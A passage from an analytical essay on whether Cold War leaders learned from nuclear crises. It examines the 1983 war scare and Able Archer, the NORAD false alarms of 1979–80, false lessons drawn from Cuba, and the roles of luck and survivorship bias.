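Miles doubts that RYaN could have had such an effect by 1983, when it was still largely a research project. The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, thought RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". A computer was therefore very unlikely to persuade anyone to start a war. But KGB stations had been receiving instructions since February 1983, and their reports could worry people in Moscow without a computer.

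Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, seems to have feared an accident more than a planned attack. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, of a "dangerous 'red line'" that the two countries might cross through miscalculation, according to notes published by the National Security Archive.

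### An airliner and a false alarm

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan called it a massacre. The Americans saw the attack as an act of cruelty, but it was probably a mistake. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, privately told Mielke that the Soviets had been convinced the plane was on a reconnaissance mission and would not have shot at a passenger plane.

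On 24 November the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border. This is a fairly clear case of simple learning, because the decision followed a particular disaster and addressed its cause. But the Politburo met in secret, so foreign governments could not know that it had learned anything.

The false alarm that made Stanislav Petrov famous came between these two dates. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system only a year old reported that American missiles were approaching. Petrov, the officer on watch, had to judge the report knowing that the country had at most 25 minutes' warning. He decided it was false, and later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war not once* says he broke protocol by not telling his superiors.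 Miles writes that the General Staff in Moscow heard Petrov's conclusion and accepted it at once. Miles has the better evidence because he cites interviews with Petrov and the memoirs of the general who commanded Soviet missile defences.

Miles also argues that officers who expected a surprise attack would have questioned Petrov's judgement. This is reasonable, but their response may reflect their low opinion of a new satellite system more than their view of Reagan.

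### Able Archer and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replied with a limited nuclear strike and, when this failed to stop them, with a much larger one. The exercise was NATO's last that autumn and consisted mainly of messages between headquarters, although earlier ones that season had moved thousands of troops. Washington kept Reagan and other senior figures out of it to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

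The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four new features in the exercise, which its defenders have called routine. According to a British report from March 1984, NATO had substantially altered its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to lower units. Imaginary forces also moved up through the alert levels from normal readiness, whereas in previous years they had been on general alert from the start. To anyone listening in, the exercise would therefore have sounded more like the approach of a real war.

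The best account of the Soviet reaction is a 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who in 1983 was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. The National Security Archive has published it. From the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany staffed their command posts around the clock and had orders to keep one squadron in each regiment armed and ready to take off within thirty minutes. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron was loading weapons it had never loaded before.

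Perroots's commander asked whether American forces should raise their own readiness, and Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify it. A month later, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this earlier. His ignorance may have been lucky, because an American alert might have confirmed what Soviet commanders feared.

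The sources disagree about when the exercise began, which makes the Soviet alert harder to interpret. The British report dates it to 2–11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects those dates, citing an American after-action report. Perroots has it starting on 3 November, and Miles puts the part involving nuclear weapons on 7–11 November. The preliminary messages may account for some of the difference. The Soviet alert started on 2 November, and if the messages began that day too, that would suggest Soviet listeners were reacting to them.

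### How dangerous was it?

The advisory board spent a year on its report and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It found that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack. It also admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. The government released the report in October 2015, after the National Security Archive (2015) had tried for twelve years to get it. Nate Jones, who worked on that effort, goes further, arguing that the Soviets mistook the exercise for the prelude to a real attack. However, all but one of the documents in his 2016 collection are Western. Such documents can show what Soviet aircraft did and how Americans interpreted it, but they are weak evidence of what the Politburo believed.

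Miles relies on East German and Czechoslovak archives and on interviews with former Soviet officials. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that it did not reflect how NATO saw the actual situation. East Germany also had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who saw no preparations for war. When the Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise, it discussed only domestic matters. Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would probably have kept the alert in place if they had expected a surprise attack.

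These sources have limits too. Andropov and his defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had both died by the end of 1984, so historians could not ask them how worried they had been. The surviving officials may have preferred to remember themselves as calm. One Soviet general said that he and his colleagues listened to NATO's nuclear communications and were confident of recognising a real order, but this is less reassuring if NATO had just changed the format of its messages.

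Miles is also too quick to trace the whole story back to Gordievsky. According to Perroots, Gordievsky knew nothing about the air force alert, which American intelligence had detected by other means. Even if Gordievsky had made everything up, there would still be good reason to think the Soviet military reacted, although the case that Soviet leaders panicked depends on his account.

Perroots's memorandum only became public in February 2021, in an official State Department history. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, concluded from the new documents that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had realised. A month later, Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, still called the scare a myth. The State Department history also printed a reply to Perroots by two senior officials, who noted that Soviet strategic forces outside the air units had not gone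 on alert. They also reported that some analysts thought Moscow wanted its measures to be seen, to push Washington into a softer line. That explanation fits poorly with one of the measures, because Soviet air units facing central Europe had stopped flying in secret and American intelligence took a week to notice.

In 2025 the State Department quietly removed these fifteen pages from the history. The National Security Archive republished them that November, together with a CIA study that acknowledges uncertainty about how far the scare reflected real fear and how far Soviet officials had used it for their own purposes. In a confidential analysis from February 1984, which the Archive also cites, the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. Because the analysis was not written for foreigners, it is better evidence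 of military anxiety than anything in *Pravda*.

On this evidence, parts of the Soviet military probably took the exercise very seriously, while the Politburo probably did not expect an attack that week. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, similarly thought in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were not especially nervous about an immediate confrontation but were very nervous about the balance of power in five or ten years. If this is right, there was still a serious failure of perception, because American officials could not tell whether an armed Soviet alert was driven by fear, routine or staged for show.

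### What Reagan learned

On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should assure them it had no plans to attack. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been discussing a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help set up channels to Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan later wrote, while his intelligence agencies were still divided, that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he would like to explore this face to face.

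Reagan's diary entry of 18 November is good evidence of learning because he wrote it privately and at the time. It shows diagnostic learning in Levy's sense, a new belief about the people he was dealing with. But it does not show that Able Archer taught him this. The report on the 4th Air Army did not arrive until December, so he cannot have been reacting to the most alarming part of the alert. He also had other reasons to think about nuclear war. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and noted that it left him "greatly depressed".

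In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for a better working relationship with Moscow and imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, finding out how much they had in common with an American couple. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, denied in 1988 that the war scare had led to the speech. He said Reagan had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. He also recalled Reagan thinking that Soviet fears were either paranoid or fake and that Washington should ignore them either way. The National Security Archive points out that Reagan's diary contradicts this last claim, but the diary does not contradict McFarlane's account of the speech. Reagan may have been planning to negotiate anyway and found another reason to do so.

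Reagan had learned something that might make war less likely, but Soviet leaders could not read his diary, and for the time being what he had learned did little to reassure them. They saw the first Pershing II missiles arrive in West Germany in late November and walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Their precautions continued after Reagan's speech. In 1984 the Soviet army interrupted its normal rotation of troops in central Europe and, apparently for the only time since the Second World War, did not send its trucks to help with the harvest.

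By the spring of 1984, a few American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow about future nuclear exercises. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from 7 November, a Soviet holiday, because the overlap made warning signs hard to read. In 1983, the weekend and the holiday had offered an innocent explanation for the absence of Soviet flights.

### The Geneva statement of 1985

Reagan finally met a Soviet leader in Geneva in November 1985. He and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken office that March, declared together that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

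Neither government had to change its mind to say this, though each had expected the other to resist it. Reagan had been using almost the same words in speeches since 1982. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Politburo had agreed on the principle since the détente of the 1970s. Yet one of Reagan's advisers saw Gorbachev's signature as "a major reversal of Soviet policy", while the Soviets, in their guidelines for the summit, treated the statement as the most they could hope to get from Reagan.

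The statement was therefore useful even though it contained no new idea, because each side now knew that the other accepted the principle. But Zubok notes that earlier Soviet leaders had also said nobody could win a nuclear war, and had still tried to match and if possible surpass the American arsenal. Washington could learn Moscow's view of nuclear war from a joint statement and still not know what weapons Moscow would build.

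### Gorbachev's change of mind

Able Archer can't have had much to do with what Gorbachev learned. He was in the Politburo in 1983 but later said that the exercise had never come to his attention. The advisory board's report opens with his remark of February 1986 that the world situation had perhaps been more "explosive" in the early 1980s than at any other time since the Second World War. But he was judging several years of tension, and he had other reasons for changing Soviet policy.

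In *Political learning by doing* (1994), Janice Gross Stein, who had studied the 1973 alert with Lebow, explains the change as a kind of trial and error. She argues that Gorbachev could learn because he had few fixed views on security and was willing to listen to experts. His wish to reform the Soviet economy and society also gave him a strong motive. He tried things, saw them fail and revised his view of the problem. Stein does not think a weaker Soviet position or a new generation of leaders would explain this by itself, because either could have led to several different policies. In 1983, for example, the CIA expected economic difficulties to do little to restrain the growth of Soviet nuclear forces.

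Zubok's history largely fits this account. Gorbachev had been a regional party secretary from a farming area and had little to do with nuclear weapons until the 1980s. When he took part in a simulated attack as leader, he refused to press the button "even for training purposes". The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 then showed him and his colleagues what radioactive fallout did to their own country. Eduard Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, said it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". In Cohen's theory, leaders learn caution from a crisis with a rival, but Chernobyl had a similar effect on the Soviet leaders.

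The best example of trial and error is the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles, but only as a package that also required Reagan to give up testing parts of his missile shield in space. Reagan refused, and the summit collapsed. Zubok thinks a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles would have succeeded. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying those missiles to the shield, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing them, including the Pershing IIs.

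This was complex learning, because Gorbachev stopped treating parity with the United States as the guarantee of Soviet security and came to see pursuing it as an obstacle to reform. Limited resources helped change his mind. Before Reykjavik, he told his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already "at the limit of our capabilities". A leader with more money might have been slower to question the need for parity.

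In September 1987 the two governments also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which would exchange routine notifications every day and leave the hotline for the leaders. In May 1988 they promised at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, going further than the 1971 agreement. Their June 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities extended the naval agreement's approach to all their armed forces and covered accidental border crossings, the dangerous use of lasers and interference with command networks.

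These measures addressed the risk of one side misreading the other's intentions more directly than the Geneva statement had. An officer who sees a missile rise from a test site does not have to guess what it means if a notice arrived the day before. But none of these measures would have covered Able Archer, which had consisted mostly of messages. The closest was another agreement of September 1989, under which each side would give two weeks' notice of one major exercise a year involving its heavy bombers.

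## False lessons and organisations that did not learn

Gorbachev's experience led him towards safer beliefs about nuclear weapons, but other people came out of Cold War crises with beliefs that were mistaken or made the next crisis more dangerous.

A false lesson is a belief that someone sincerely draws from experience but that the full record does not support. Within hours of Khrushchev's announcement that he was withdrawing his missiles from Cuba, Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents and misled them about how the crisis had ended, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). He told Truman that he had rejected the demand about American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy knew better, so he drew no false lesson himself. But Truman, if he believed Kennedy, had good reason to conclude that the Soviets had backed down without getting those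 missiles removed, which would still count as learning in Levy's neutral sense.

### How experience misleads

False lessons often come from missing information, as when General Clay did not know about the private deal that ended the standoff at Checkpoint Charlie.

People also have motives to claim success. An official who helped manage a crisis would rather believe that his skill ended it than that luck did, and after telling the story that way for a few years he may believe it completely.

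The third source is reasoning from a single vivid case, as Khrushchev did after Suez. One case can't show which of several causes mattered.

### Firmness in Cuba and bombing in Vietnam

All three may have affected what Americans learned from the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account by two journalists close to Kennedy, Charles Bartlett and Stewart Alsop. They quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk as saying the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had just blinked. They also accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" because he had favoured trading missile bases. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy himself added that line to the draft. So readers learned that there had been no trade and that proposing one was appeasement.

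*Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) uses American and Soviet records to show that the account of a confrontation at sea was also wrong. Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than 24 hours before the supposed encounter. Few people at the time had grounds to question the story. When the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, only a handful of observers accused Kennedy of a secret trade, according to *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, and the officials who knew about the trade kept quiet until the late 1980s.

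The military historian Eliot Cohen argued in the 1980s that success in the Cuban missile crisis led to failure in Vietnam. In Dobbs's summary, Kennedy's advisers came to believe that they had mastered crisis management. They thought the quarantine had shown Khrushchev their determination and that he had understood. When they later planned the bombing of North Vietnam, they increased it in controlled steps to send Hanoi a similar signal, and President Johnson chose some of the targets himself. Hanoi did not back down and matched each escalation with its own.

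The main witness for this view is Clark Clifford, who replaced Robert McNamara as defence secretary in 1968. He wrote in his 1991 memoir that the lessons of Cuba had "deeply influenced" the architects of the Vietnam War, who thought a country as small as North Vietnam could not stand up to American power when Moscow had failed to. Clifford knew these men well, but he was writing more than twenty years later about other people's beliefs, and he had turned against their policy. Private records from 1964 and 1965 would be better evidence.

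The secrecy of the Jupiter trade explains only part of how Washington misread the 1962 crisis. McNamara, Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, three of the main planners of the Vietnam War, knew about the trade, according to the Wilson Center, so they can't have believed that firmness alone had won. They may still have overrated their own skill, partly out of pride and partly because they didn't yet know about some of the worst dangers, such as the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. The secrecy could have misled Johnson, whom nobody had told about the trade. It may also have made any concession to Hanoi look weaker to Congress and the public than it should have.

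There were other reasons for bombing in steps. Johnson feared that China would intervene, as it had in Korea in 1950, and this was a good reason for restraint whatever had happened in Cuba. In 1961 the Kennedy administration had also adopted "flexible response", the idea of meeting each threat with proportionate force. Cuba was therefore probably only one of several causes of the policy, and gave officials more confidence in a method they already liked.

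### The Soviet resolve never to be outgunned

According to an often repeated story, the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator, John McCloy, soon after the Cuban missile crisis that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. In 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory. By about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the Americans did. The story and the buildup suggest, but do not prove, that Soviet officials learned from their humiliation in Cuba that they must never again face a crisis from a weaker position.

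But Moscow already wanted more missiles before the crisis. It had approved work on the R-36, one of the two main missiles of the build-up, in April 1962. Khrushchev's decision to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba is also evidence that he already thought being behind was a serious handicap. However, Moscow did not approve the UR-100, which it later deployed in larger numbers than the R-36, until the spring of 1963. Cuba probably strengthened the case for a build-up that was already under way, and perhaps made it faster and larger. Kuznetsov's remark adds little, since a diplomat who has just had to retreat has good reason to sound defiant.

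It is also unclear whether the lesson was false. Even with more missiles at home, the Soviet Union would have faced far stronger American conventional forces around Cuba. But some of the new Soviet missiles were in silos, which reduced the pressure to fire early. Soviet officials may have been wrong about why they lost in 1962 and still have made their country more secure.

### Two theories of dangerous organisations

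Leaders can misread a crisis because they see only part of it. We might expect a military organisation to do better with its own equipment, because it has engineers and written procedures and can investigate each failure.

High reliability theorists think that well-run organisations can manage dangerous technology very safely. They accept that individuals make mistakes but argue that good design can compensate. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions they identified, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and learning from near misses. Backups are especially important to the theory. If each of two warning systems gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days.

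Scott Sagan tested this theory against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The test favoured the theory, because few organisations have had as much money, discipline or reason to avoid accidents. Sagan nevertheless sided with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are normal in some kinds of system. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons. Complex systems contain hidden connections, so a backup can fail from the same cause as the thing it backs up. Tightly coupled systems, in which one step follows quickly from another, let a failure spread before anyone can stop it. People in an organisation also have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents.

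After a near miss, a high reliability theorist can say that the safeguards caught the error, while Sagan can say that the error should not have got so far. Since both can explain the same event and no accidental nuclear war has happened, their theories are hard to test. What the organisation did afterwards and whether the problem came back are more informative.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

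The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected warnings of missile attack at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of a launch and radars then tracked the missile. NORAD passed its findings to the Strategic Air Command and to two Pentagon command posts, which also received some data directly from the sensors.

Ambiguous warnings were common. US senators Hart and Goldwater counted 78 occasions in 1979 on which duty officers had to confer about a possible threat to North America (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). On 3 October that year, a radar registered a falling piece of rocket as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at four in the morning. He said it made him wonder how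 to use his last four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The more serious failure came on 9 November. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live warning display. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them showed none. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Officers noticed the contradictions within about a minute and dismissed the attack in under six.

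Some NORAD officers had seen the risk before the accident. They had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their request was turned down for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the failure to Carter in a memorandum, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown called the failure a "freak incident" and wrote that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. The rule forbade connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned. He also wrote that the events were reassuring on the whole. In March 1980 NORAD's commander also reported "stringent safeguards" against a recurrence, although he still did not know whether a person or a computer had caused the error.

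### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed different numbers, which helped convince officers that the attack was not real.

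Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. This fits Sagan's theory well, because the false warning came from a safety check. But high reliability theorists can point out that another safety measure, the direct feeds from the sensors, allowed officers to recognise the error.

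NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A White House memo that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), called the information "almost identical" to that of 3 June.

This time the repairs went further. NORAD changed the format of the line-check message, added software to catch errors in outgoing messages and installed a display that let its officers see, for the first time, what it was sending to others. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. NORAD also got its separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The auditors judged that the failures of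 November and June had been preventable.

Brown also changed his mind. In November he had treated the failure as a single fault with a single cure. After the alerts of May and June he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to a document published by the National Security Archive. By July he expected unforeseen faults, and warned that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. This was a better lesson, but he reached it only after several more false alarms.

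### What the organisations learned

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war in June, because people had correctly judged the false information. This seems right about those two days. But Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Officers who calmly dismiss a strange warning in a quiet week might not do so after a week of crisis like the one in October 1962.

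NORAD learned to repair particular faults and to react less hastily. In June no fighters took off, and the president's aircraft taxied but stayed on the ground. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, found that later warning failures did not set off alerts. But in 1985 the GAO told Congress that although NORAD had addressed the causes of its false events, "the false events have not stopped". In Argyris's terms, this was mostly single-loop learning, because officials corrected each error but were slower to question the system that produced the errors. In that system, four Air Force commands shared responsibility for missile warning, and NORAD had to use standard computers, despite having protested that they were inadequate.

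Secrecy made it harder to learn from false warnings. On 28 October 1962, while a test tape was simulating an attack, American radar operators mistook a satellite for a missile from Cuba. False warnings from the Cuban missile crisis remained almost unknown for many years, so few people outside the warning system could have cited them when NORAD asked for a separate test computer. Historians still disagree about the date of one of the most frightening moments of 1979–80, when Odom told Brzezinski by phone that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980.

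Secrecy and pride also made it harder for Washington to learn with Moscow. After the November alarm, Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors carried "a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting and worried about American complacency. The two navies had discussed their dangerous encounters every year since the early 1970s, but nobody used Brezhnev's complaint to start similar discussions about false warnings. Less than four years later, Petrov faced a false warning on the Soviet side.

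The evidence that officials feared blame is less direct. In 1979 they told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape, although engineers could not reproduce the failure and did not know exactly how it had happened. In 1980 they emphasised the cheap chip, while the auditors emphasised weak procedures and software checks. Blaming a careless operator or a bad chip was less embarrassing than blaming the system's design, but it was also easier to explain to a newspaper. The Air Force's record of the U-2 that strayed over Siberia in 1962 is harder to excuse. Dobbs found that the official history of the pilot's unit called the mission "100 percent successful" and left out his thousand-mile detour.

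A single crisis could therefore push beliefs in opposite directions. The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy more worried about accidents, but it probably also made some of his advisers too confident in calibrated force and some Soviet officials keener to build missiles. Anyone defending premise 2 of the learning argument has to show that the safer beliefs influenced later conduct more than the others did.

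## Whether learning, changed circumstances or luck kept the peace

Even if the safer lessons had more influence than the dangerous ones, they may not be the reason the Cold War passed without a nuclear war. The superpowers' circumstances may have become safer whatever their leaders believed, or the superpowers may have been lucky. All of these explanations can be partly true, so premise 2 depends on whether learning explains anything that changed circumstances and luck don't.

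### Safer weapons and a settled Germany

By the early 1970s both sides had secure second-strike forces, with hundreds of missiles in silos and more on submarines at sea, so their leaders could wait to find out whether a warning was real. Reconnaissance satellites also let each government count the other's missiles. But better technology also created dangers, as newer warning systems produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

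The historian Trachtenberg offers a political explanation in *A Constructed Peace* (1999). He argues that the most dangerous issue of the early Cold War was Germany, above all the Soviet fear that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. Moscow pressed on Berlin because the Western powers were weak there. By 1963 the "web of understandings" behind the Limited Test Ban Treaty had settled the disputes over Berlin and West German nuclear weapons, and American troops stayed to protect West Germany. After that, neither superpower had much to gain in Europe that was worth risking a war for.

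If circumstances like these kept the peace, a president who had no part in the Cuban missile crisis should have been as careful afterwards as one who had sat in ExComm. Danger should also have returned wherever forces were vulnerable or a dispute was still open. The later crises fit this rather well. The 1973 crisis arose in the Middle East, which had no equivalent of the German settlement, and it was most dangerous at sea, where each fleet could expect to lose if it fired second. In 1983, Soviet fears grew as new American missiles threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate. If learning had been the main cause of caution, that caution should have carried over better to new places and new weapons.

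Learning better explains the timing of the first change. Khrushchev became more careful within months of the Cuban missile crisis, years before the Soviet Union had a large and well-protected missile force. The settlement Trachtenberg describes came at about the same time, but the scare over Cuba may be part of the reason people agreed to it.

Some of the safer circumstances also came from learning. Kennedy replaced the Jupiter missiles with submarines partly because, if Bundy is right, the crisis had convinced him that exposed missiles were dangerous. Any credit submarines get for the later calm therefore belongs partly to that lesson.

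### The case for luck

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that luck had prevented nuclear war in 1962. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had written in *Esquire* in 1969 that Kennedy's success was "plain dumb luck". Their reasons differed. By 2003 McNamara had been shocked to learn of the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Acheson had wanted to bomb the missile sites and was explaining how a policy he disagreed with had worked anyway. We should be as careful with participants who credit luck as with those who credit their own skill.

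An outcome is lucky, as the word is used here, if it depended on something nobody had arranged and that could easily have been different. If Orlov's account of the submarine B-59 is right, it was lucky that Arkhipov was on board. It was perhaps also lucky that Perroots had not heard about the Soviet alert in Poland when he advised against raising American readiness in 1983. Luck mattered less when American officers dismissed the false attack warning of June 1980, because they could check it against separate data from the sensors.

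Weiner (2023) observes that people usually describe nuclear accidents as though deterrence "fails safe". In these accounts, calmer people prevail, the safeguards work, and the problems look like rare exceptions we must tolerate for the sake of security. The alternative, which she takes from the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, is that the good outcomes were coincidental.

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear crises is dangerous, and that people have failed to learn this from the crises they survived. He used unpublished French records to study how France interpreted the Cuban missile crisis over the years, and found that some sources of this overconfidence were especially acute there. He also disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. This is a problem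 for Cohen's theory that leaders learn through fear, because a government that felt little fear during a crisis may learn mainly that crises are manageable.

If it was mainly luck that kept the peace, near misses should keep occurring however much experience the two sides have, and the people who stop them from escalating should not be drawing on lessons from earlier ones. The record of 1983 seems to fit this, which is some evidence against premise 2. Petrov reasoned from the small number of missiles on his screen and Perroots from a lack of evidence, and neither seems to have been applying a lesson from the Cuban missile crisis.

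The historian Gavin (2020), however, suggests in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. If so, the superpowers needed much less luck after 1962. That would support premise 1, that crises became safer, but would not explain why.

### What surviving four crises can show

The superpowers came through every crisis, but that does not prove that they learned. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there were four crises, each with some chance of ending in nuclear war.

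| | Crisis 1 | Crisis 2 | Crisis 3 | Crisis 4 | Chance of surviving all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders learn | 33% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| Nobody learns | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 47% |
| Risk is low throughout | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 96% |

We get the last column by multiplying the chances of surviving each crisis. When leaders learn, this is 0.67 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.46. When nobody learns, it is 0.83⁴, or about 0.47. Someone who first thought the two histories equally likely, and then saw all four crises end peacefully, should lower the chance that leaders had learned only from 50 to 49 per cent.

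The leaders who learned needed as much luck as those who didn't, because their first two crises were so dangerous. Luck and learning could therefore both have helped keep the peace. The superpowers may have been lucky to survive long enough to learn.

Surviving four crises is some evidence of the overall level of risk. Someone who initially thought risks of 1 per cent and 17 per cent per crisis equally likely should end up about 67 per cent confident in the lower figure. But four crises are a very small sample. If the risk was the same each time, surviving all four rules out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only risks above about 53 per cent per crisis. Bennett, in a volume from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, compares the number of nuclear close calls with the numbers of space shuttle flights and crashes, and thinks there have been too few close calls for anyone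 to assess the likelihood of nuclear use with much confidence.

Hellman, in the same volume, is more willing to make estimates. He thinks the events of the 1962 crisis show that the world would have to be extremely lucky to survive more than a few like it. This seems better than counting peaceful endings, because it uses what happened during the crisis as well as how it turned out.

### What survivors can infer

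Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that made it through a selection process. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each go through the four crises, with a 17 per cent risk of nuclear war in each crisis. About 475 of them avoid nuclear war. Historians in those worlds look back on four crises that ended without nuclear war, and many of them probably credit wise statesmanship, even though nobody got better at handling crises. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that a "survivability bias" of this kind has characterised scholarship so far.

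Philosophers disagree about how far to take this point. On one view, we can't infer anything from our survival about how risky the past was, because we could never have observed anything else. The person who moved to 67 per cent above should then go back to 50. In a 2010 paper on what they called the "anthropic shadow", Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that risk estimates based on the historical record tend to be too low, because disasters that would have wiped out all observers can't appear in any observer's past.

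The philosopher John Leslie gave a well-known example that supports the other side. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. Although he could not have observed his own death, he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low.

Leslie's side seems right, at least about the Cold War. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a huge number of people but probably not everyone, and historians in Argentina or New Zealand could have recorded it. Since survivors could have observed a war, its absence is ordinary evidence. But whichever side is right, survival can't show whether leaders learned.

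### Tests with more countries

Looking beyond the superpowers gives a larger sample. In *When Will They Ever Learn?*, Leng (1983) studied six pairs of states that had each gone through three successive crises, 18 disputes in all. He expected leaders to focus on how the last crisis had ended and to interpret it in terms of power and resolve. They would repeat a strategy that had succeeded and become more coercive if it had failed. He found a significant shift towards coercion, but only after unsuccessful crises.

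The sample is still small, with only 24 chances to carry a lesson into the next crisis (two for each state in each pair). But the finding matters because it shows that learning from a crisis can easily make the next one worse. *Crisis Learning Games* (Leng 1988) later used game theory to examine why greater coercion is likely to have consequences that leaders don't want, with or without nuclear weapons.

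Khrushchev's path from Berlin to Cuba fits Leng's pattern closely. When his pressure over Berlin failed, he looked for a stronger position from which to apply more. His conduct after Cuba doesn't fit, because he became less coercive after a much more public failure. That change suggests something unusual happened to him in October 1962, and it is some of the better evidence for premise 2. But he may instead have just run out of ways to apply pressure.

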